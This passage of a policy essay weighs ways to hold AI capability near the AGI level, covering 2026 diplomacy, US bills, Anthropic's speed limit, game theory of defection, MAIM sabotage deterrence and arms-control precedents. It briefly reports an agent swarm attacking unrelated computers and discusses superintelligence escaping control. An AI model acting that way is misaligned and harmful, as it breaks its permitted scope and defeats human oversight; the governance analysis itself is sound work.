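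Finally, the treaty would need a firm limit on chip production, which the MIRI draft leaves optional. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the capability level where the pause began sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries have good reason to cooperate for only 18.9 months. The period rises to 25.5 months with verified safety research on both sides, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that a hold would become harder to maintain each year if chip production continued to grow.

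### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments were still far from negotiating any of this. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, including political leaders and AI companies, in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron's three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

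According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to create a common framework for testing models for dangerous uses and loss of control, and to publish results that were not sensitive. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders test their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

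Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories. But *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Britain planned to raise AI during its 2027 G20 presidency, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

The Paris Call sets no limit on capability. Its plans for sharing information resemble the first stage of the MIRI proposal, but that stage depends on a joint declaration by the United States and China. The US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, but neither country signed the Call.

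United Nations representatives also took part. Two weeks later, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. China's economic planning agency had said in early November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent that danger, but the essay's warning does not show that China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

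## What would current bills and company rules do?

Members of the US Congress have proposed bans on superintelligence and on self-improving AI. AI companies have proposed slower development instead, and set some rules for themselves. To hold capability near the AGI level, at least one of these measures would have to stop a company that already had an AGI from building a more capable system.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

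Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. It would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

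According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years.

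Both versions of the bill went to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. That week, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, and an executive order rules out mandatory licences for new models.

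### Would the ban cover AGI itself?

That depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the sponsors changed their definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. Stan and The Standard also describe the bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most domains. Every version also covers any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of how it compares with people on ordinary tasks.

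The earlier wording would have banned AGI, because a system at the level of the median person matches human performance by definition. Another Senate bill, S. 2604 (as reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor), defines AGI in almost the same words, as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

The earlier wording might have covered a product already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the plan, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors also wanted the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

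"Exceeds" leaves room for AGI, but perhaps very little, because the phrase doesn't specify which people a system has to exceed. Suppose an AGI tested in 100 domains did better than the median person in 70 of them but better than the best expert in only 20. It would be illegal if compared with the median person, since it would exceed human performance in most domains, but it would be legal if compared with the best experts, and so would much stronger systems. The first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks, so a court that compared it with the median person would be almost as certain to ban it as under the earlier wording.

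An earlier bill avoids some of this difficulty. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, as ETO AGORA reproduces it, requires a superintelligence to have several characteristics, including matching or exceeding people across most domains and being able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments. A system that only answered questions would therefore fall outside the definition, however well it answered them. The bill also covers AI that people can "easily" modify to have all the characteristics, so a company probably could not avoid it by leaving out a simple scaffold.

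Politicians don't use the terms consistently either. In December 2026, Representative Ro Khanna defined AGI as "AI that exceeds human capabilities", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. That is close to what Sanders and Casar call superintelligence. Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A law that banned superintelligence without defining it precisely could therefore be read as banning AGI, or even AI in general.

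### What the owner of an AGI could still do

Suppose the courts decided that the ban permitted AGI. If the AGI had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, the pause would keep its owner from fine-tuning it or training a larger successor. But under the reported terms, the owner could still run a model it had already released. It could add copies, run them faster and use more computation on each task. It could also use the copies to develop new training methods, and test these on models below the threshold.

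Other parts of the bill might prevent this. The Standard reports that it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which would cover any AGI able to do AI research. According to Roll Call, it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes the capacity for self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for.

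If these characteristics were grounds for a ban, few AGIs would be legal. A system that programs as well as a professional can probably rewrite parts of its own scaffold, and one that writes as well as a person can deceive people. The bill could then stop development before AGI, even though its main definition seems to allow AGI.

The pause would be a poor way to hold capability at a chosen level, because its length depends on the department and not on what AI can do. A president could end it sooner by hiring staff quickly and approving permissive rules, or prolong it indefinitely by refusing to staff the department. After the pause, holding capability near the AGI level would depend on the department refusing charters for anything stronger than an AGI.

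### Banning self-improvement instead

Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar bill, but in September 2026 he announced plans for his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license training and deployment, regulate advanced chips, and receive reports from independent auditors inside every leading laboratory. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan from CNBC's account of a summary.

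The ban would target full RSI. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna describes the target as AI that trains itself rather than being trained by people, and says that nobody can build it yet. On that description, Anthropic could comply while AI took part in more than 90% of its research, as long as people stayed in charge. An AGI's owner could have thousands of copies of it design the next model and have an employee approve each training run. This loop would be slower than full RSI, but it could still lead to superintelligence. The ban itself would do little to stop it, so the agency would have to use its power over licences.

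The ban also would not affect larger training runs designed by people, or bigger teams of AGIs doing other work. In December, Khanna went further, repeating his call for a global pause on both recursive self-improvement and AGI, though he accepted that a comprehensive treaty was not close.

Bills with more Republican support set no limit on capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would need that ability for a government to enforce a hold on capability, but the bill would not specify when they must use it.

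The draft Great American AI Act, also bipartisan, relies on voluntary standards and mandatory incident reports. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would also keep states from passing their own laws on frontier model development, so a state such as California could not impose a hold by itself. Even these requirements may go too far for House Speaker Mike Johnson. He told CNBC that he hoped any limits would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

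### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

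Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models. If a slowdown gave them even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he argues, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes people can build it safely.

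The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. A gain in capability would trigger the wait, so better training methods would not weaken it the way they weaken a compute cap.

Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a significant gain. If they set the threshold at ten points on some index, a company could release three models in a row, each six points better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

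Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, or later if its safety work has not progressed enough. It has paused the general release of new frontier models as well. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

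These measures would delay the owner of an AGI in building something stronger, but wouldn't prevent it unless the agency kept extending the wait. Even then, the new model could do any other work, and older models could continue the research.

### How much time would the waits add?

In a simple estimate, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) assumes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of Amodei's "extra year or two".

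These totals assume that research stops during each wait, but the company's older model can keep working. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

w × (1 − 1/s) days

For example, if the new model would double the pace of research, the company does as much research during a 14-day wait as it would do in seven days with the new model, so it loses only seven days. The table shows the delay over six generations, assuming each takes longer to build than the wait lasts.

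| Length of each wait | If research stops | If each model would double the pace | If each model would raise the pace by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to a single training run could therefore gain as much time as six or more of its 14-day waits.

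Waits would matter more if AI research accelerated without human help. In the earlier example of a software intelligence explosion, the first doubling of efficiency took two months, and each later doubling took three quarters as long as the one before. Without waits, ten doublings would take about seven and a half months. If each doubling counted as a new model and older versions kept working during the waits, ten doublings would take about nine and a half months with 14-day waits and 17 months with 90-day waits.

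The waits also stop the doublings in the example from getting faster without limit. Because the systems doing the research are always at least 14 or 90 days old, only a finite number of doublings fit into any period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits this example well. But ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, so even 90-day waits would give governments less than a year and a half to impose a hold.

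### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The 2025 safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set capability thresholds for AI research, but at different levels.

Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its higher threshold was AI that could achieve in one year what would take two at the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's lower threshold was a model that helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. Its "critical" threshold was fully automated AI research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's thresholds were AI that made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and AI that could replace any Google team working to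 improve AI at about the same cost.

A company could therefore cross one framework's threshold and fall well short of another's. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models nearly twice as fast as before. That speed-up is close to Anthropic's higher threshold, although METR compared the pace with a different period from the one the threshold uses. The same speed-up would be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Whether it would meet Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what the company means by "substantially".

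OpenAI's framework came closest to holding capability in place, because the company promised to halt further development at the critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. An AGI that could do AI research without people would reach that threshold. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the model had reached it and whether the safeguards were adequate. Under both this framework and Jakub Pachocki's later proposal of common limits, the limit rises as safety improves, so neither would keep capability at the AGI level permanently.

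Companies can also change their promises. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need third-level protections, in May 2025, the policy lacked the detailed warning tests that the original commitment called for. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The revision may have been sensible, but a company that can revise its own limits can also remove one just before a model reaches it.

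### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, before either of Amodei's essays, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would also be useful for holding capability near the AGI level, but many of the signatories may not want that. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

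On that view, pacing would reduce a future acceleration, but capability would still pass the AGI level sooner than at the present speed. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies worry about losing control of the pace, but it is not good evidence that they would support stopping at AGI.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that it almost leaves him speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop because slowing down a little does not remove the danger. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but won't adopt that wait unless competitors do. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome.

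Amodei's reluctance has an obvious commercial reason. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he considers even the six-week delay very substantial because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If each new model would double the pace of research, six 90-day waits would set Anthropic back about nine months, probably more than its lead. This is a good argument for binding every company by law, but Häggström's objection that the resulting delay would be too short would still apply.

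Mowshowitz doubts that the other elements of Amodei's plan would have much force. A developer could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He argues that Anthropic itself has submitted one framework under California's SB 53 and kept a different policy for its own decisions. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, which would show whether Amodei objects to a pause mainly because of rivals.

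Casar objects to letting companies set their own limits. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". When Anthropic proposed international coordination to slow or pause AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is some evidence against that, but a delay of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than a hold would be.

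Other critics fear that such rules would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. This objection is weak against the waiting period, which would not affect a company until it built a model that advanced the frontier. It is stronger against charters, advance approval and compulsory insurance, which large companies can more easily afford. Yet those requirements come mainly from Sanders, Casar and Khanna, and Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives asked for.

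Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. Freedom Bunker quotes him as arguing that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy, but not about the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can refuse charters or keep extending a wait could hold capability at the AGI level, but it could also favour one company, give in to a president who wants superintelligence, or let the government's own projects continue while everyone else had to stop.

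## Who would break the limit, and what could deter them?

If the United States and China agreed to hold AI at the AGI level, each would still have working AGIs, chips and researchers, which is most of what it would need to go further. Whether either cheated would depend on what its leaders hoped to gain, what they feared, and whether they expected the other side to find out.

### A game between two states

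A simple game, adapted from the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how these beliefs interact. Each state either keeps to the hold or builds superintelligence. If both hold, each scores 0. If only one builds, it gets there first, and if both build, each has an even chance of doing so. The winner gains W at the other's expense if it keeps control of its system. With probability q it loses control, and then both states lose D. A state that cheats while the other holds can expect

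(1 − q) × W − q × D

If W is 10, D is 90 and q is 5%, cheating is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. The table gives the expected score of the state choosing between the rows.

| | The other state holds | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, but when both build, both end up worse off than if they had both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The next table changes one belief at a time.

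| What leaders believe | Change in the game | Score for cheating on a state that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 5 |
| Superintelligence gives a smaller advantage | W falls from 10 to 3 | −1.65 |
| It is more likely to escape its builder's control | q rises from 5% to 20% | −10 |
| The other state would probably notice | 60% chance that it finds out in time to join the race on equal terms | −0.7 |

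Any one of these changes makes the expected loss from cheating larger than the expected gain. If W is 10, D is 90 and there is no chance of detection, this happens once the risk of losing control exceeds 10%.

But a state that expects the other to build should still build. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold and one in which both build. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. With W at 3, a state should hold only if it is at least 63% sure that the other will. With W at 10 and q at 20%, 44% is enough.

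The beliefs also tend to change together. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the blog post quotes, argued in 2024 that governments that took the dangers of superintelligence seriously would realise how much power it offered. If W rose to 30 and q to 20%, cheating would be worth 6, slightly more than in the starting case. Warning leaders about superintelligence therefore helps only if it raises their fear of losing control more than their hopes of winning.

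Experts disagree about how much a state would gain by breaking the limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it gives a lasting lead. Nobody can test these claims in advance, so leaders may act on whichever their advisers find most convincing.

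### The state that is behind

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed game in which one state can be ahead. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If winning gives only 70% of the winner-takes-all advantage, that threshold falls to 0.8.

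Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. But a "pause" in this model is slow, careful development, which still gives the state an 18% chance of winning. The result does not carry over to a real hold, because a state that stopped development would have no such chance.

In the model, the trailing state can have a reason to cheat when the leader does not. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good, the leader does best to pause and the trailing state does best to race, since cutting corners is its only realistic way to catch up.

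Current politics does not fit this pattern well. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence, while the president of the leading country has said his government will encourage it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite public warnings, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. But those institutes mostly test models, and a government can fund testing while it continues to race.

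A state could also hold capability near the AGI level without an agreement. The researcher Carl Shulman opposes this in a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* He argues that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead would shrink, and it would have less time for safety work when that work mattered most. Another commenter replies that China might slow down too, because it copies American models. Shulman accepts that this would happen to some extent, but expects the gap to close anyway.

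In practice, states would choose repeatedly whether to keep to the limit. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models countries that earn money from AI each year until one of them reaches the final breakthrough. In the model, cooperation is easier to sustain when careful development pays well in the meantime and the breakthrough is unlikely in any one year. If superintelligence is the breakthrough, a hold at AGI meets the first condition, because both countries would be earning a great deal from their AGIs and could lose that income in a race. It may not meet the second, because a country with AGI could already be close to superintelligence.

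### Does competition favour states that cheat?

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to doubt that any limit could last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted the old saying that technology "merely opens the door", but added that military and economic competition forces people through it. If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Governments could therefore feel forced to adopt the technology even if they don't want it for its own sake.

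Every capable state would have to keep to the hold, while a single defector could end it. If ten states each had an independent 1% chance of breaking it in any year, the chance that all ten would keep it for ten years would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Dafoe's argument applies only to technology that benefits whoever adopts it. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would not outcompete its neighbours. Other states can also reduce the rewards that drive competition by cutting off a defector's chips or attacking its data centres. The argument is therefore strong against a limit that relies on goodwill, but weaker against one that is effectively enforced.

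### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of enforcement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

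Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

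Delaney gives these premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, so the probability that all three are true is about 25%. These are personal estimates, but they show how a person can find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion.

MAIM is also a policy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states will be tempted to attack a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone plans for it, so governments should make the threat predictable. A state would announce what it would not tolerate, above all large numbers of AIs doing AI research without people. If a rival went ahead, the state would escalate from covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Building data centres far from cities would limit deaths, and inspections would reduce false alarms.

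Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground and on a fragile supply of chips, and because AI companies have lax security. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on attacking first, so the attacker doesn't need weapons that can survive a strike.

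In principle, this policy could enforce a limit near the AGI level. Companies could use AGIs for ordinary work, but automated AI research would trigger a response.

### Would the threat work?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its red lines are the weakest part. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Foreign spies would also have to distinguish automated research from ordinary programming. A state could use threats to help it demand inspections, but without inspections it might not know when to carry out those threats.

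Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections superintelligence arrives months or years after research is automated, which leaves enough time to respond. They add that vague red lines can work. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But they concede that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" would not influence a rival's behaviour.

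The events of 2026 support MIRI on this point. Within months, AI came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Outsiders learned this because the company announced it, and a foreign government would have struggled to decide when to object.

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of the machines it could have affected, according to MIRI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently. If each attack delayed a project by six months, holding it back for ten years would take twenty successful attacks.

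Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful. A state that had to protect itself against sabotage would have less to spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clear. They want MAIM to delay development for some years, until states can agree on better verification. That aim is reasonable if the limit is temporary, but a delay of some years would not be enough to sustain a permanent limit.

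The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looked harmless, but they think one might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders might therefore ignore the threat of sabotage while acting on it still carried little risk, and believe it only when the danger of war was greatest. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

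Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because a state that doubted that superintelligence mattered would have no reason to attack. MAIM works only if such states change their minds and prepare to strike.

A hold at AGI needs excellent security to keep thieves from copying the model, but MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Governments could try to protect the model files while leaving power lines and cooling equipment exposed. That would remove the mildest forms of sabotage and leave physical attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if missiles were the only option left.

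Later proposals try to avoid these problems. MIRI suggests moving the red lines to advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see, though this would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI. Another variant would put most advanced chips in a few international facilities that any member state could shut down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead make the United States more resilient to whatever AI its rivals build, without trying to win the race or slow it.

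### Published models, stolen models and falling costs

Threats against data centres deter only opponents who have data centres to lose. A criminal group with a copy of an AGI could rent chips under false names or spread its work over many small sites.

The easiest way to get a copy of an AGI would be to download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network for anyone to run and modify. If a company published an AGI this way, no government could recall it, and users could remove its safeguards by training it further. Holding capability near the AGI level would therefore require banning publication before the first AGI appeared. The ban might also have to cover somewhat weaker models that users could upgrade.

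Model theft could give an AGI to people who never agreed to the hold, but it would also reduce the reward for cheating. Delaney points out that if China could steal American models even during an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. In the two-state game, this would lower W.

For anyone who held a copy of the AGI, turning it into a superintelligence would get cheaper every year as better chips and methods accumulated. The table assumes that this step would cost $10 billion at the start of the hold. The middle column assumes that costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. The last column assumes that research on methods stops and only chips improve, by 1.5-fold a year.

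| Years into the hold | Cost if chips and methods improve | Cost if only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 | $156 million | $3 billion |
| 5 | $10 million | $1.3 billion |
| 8 | $150,000 | $390 million |

The starting figure is invented, but a different one would only shift the dates. Even if it were $100 billion, eight years of progress in both chips and methods would bring the cost below $2 million. A hold that allowed research on methods to continue would therefore have to restrain a few companies at first, but would eventually have to try to restrain millions of people. Under a complete research ban, for at least eight years only states and large companies could afford to break the hold, and deterrence works best on them.

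Governments and companies that kept to the limit would have some protection of their own, because they would run far more AGIs than any criminal group and could use them to find intruders and repair software. They might lose that advantage once someone built a superintelligence.

### Three precedents

Sharpe rejects the idea that AGI is inevitable, and points to technologies that people have restrained before. The table compares three cases.

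| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules restrain | The spread of weapons to more states, under a treaty of 1968 | All development and stockpiling, under a convention of 1972 | Creating a cloned child, under many national laws |
| How anyone checks | International inspectors and national spies | The convention has no inspectors | Medical regulators and scientists' own norms |
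| Value of the forbidden thing | Very high for a threatened state | Doubtful, though Soviet leaders thought it high | Low for almost everyone |
| Result | Nine states have the weapons | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | No confirmed case |

Nuclear non-proliferation is the most encouraging precedent because it has limited the spread of a weapon that states badly wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Inspectors could look for uranium, reactors and enrichment plants, and most states gained protection or civilian technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. But North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006.

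The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a limit near the AGI level would require the leading AI powers to give up the most valuable systems themselves. A violation could also be more dangerous. The world has survived having nine nuclear powers because a new one cannot easily disarm the rest, but if superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a single violator could overpower every other country.

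The Soviet biological weapons programme is closer to what a hold would have to prevent. It secretly employed around 40,000 people after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, some of them in institutes that also did civilian research. Western governments underestimated its size until scientists began defecting in 1989. AI research is similarly easy to disguise as permitted work, and a project staffed by AGIs would need far fewer people who might defect. But it would need many chips, which governments can track more easily than bacterial cultures. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence against a hold without inspections, but weaker evidence against one that monitors chips.

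Bans on human cloning are a poor model for a limit on AI capability. They face little pressure, since a cloned child would give its parents or their country no advantage over anyone else, and scientists broadly agree that attempts would be unsafe. For now, superintelligence is much more like nuclear weapons, because leaders could expect to gain an advantage from it. It would look more like cloning if they came to see it as almost certain to escape control, because nobody would then expect to gain from it.

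### The price of enforcement

An enforcement system strong enough to stop every violation could do harm. Inspectors would see commercial secrets and might see customers' private data. AIs that checked how people used AGIs could also report those people's political opinions. The body in charge would decide who could run the most capable AI systems, and its officials could use that power to favour their own country, punish critics or protect companies that already had an AGI.

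Supporters reply that the oversight could be narrow. The MIRI draft's chip register, for example, would leave out nearly every private person. Mowshowitz dismisses talk of a "global totalitarian surveillance state" in the debate over limits on AI chips, because governments already enforce similar controls in many industries.

This reply is strong at the start of a hold but weakens over time. If a forbidden project needed 100,000 chips in the first year, fourfold yearly gains from better chips and methods would reduce that to about 100 chips after five years and six after seven. If governments restricted research on better methods, the project would still need about 13,000 chips after five years, so oversight of chips could stay narrower. But governments would then have to monitor researchers, which intrudes much more on ordinary freedom. In a long hold, they would therefore have to monitor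 either more and more computers or the people who could make those computers more useful.

Legal safeguards could limit abuse. One agency could inspect while another decided on penalties, courts could review both, and emergency powers could expire unless legislators renewed them. Power might also become concentrated without a hold on capability. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could rule the others, and that a superintelligence outside human control could rule everyone.

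## Should development stop before AGI, at AGI or not at all?

Even a hold that worked perfectly would delay whatever good superintelligence might do, so people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous still disagree about whether and when to stop. Some would stop as soon as possible, before anyone builds AGI. Others would build AGI first and use it to make the next step safer, and some would not stop at all.

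### Why stop earlier?

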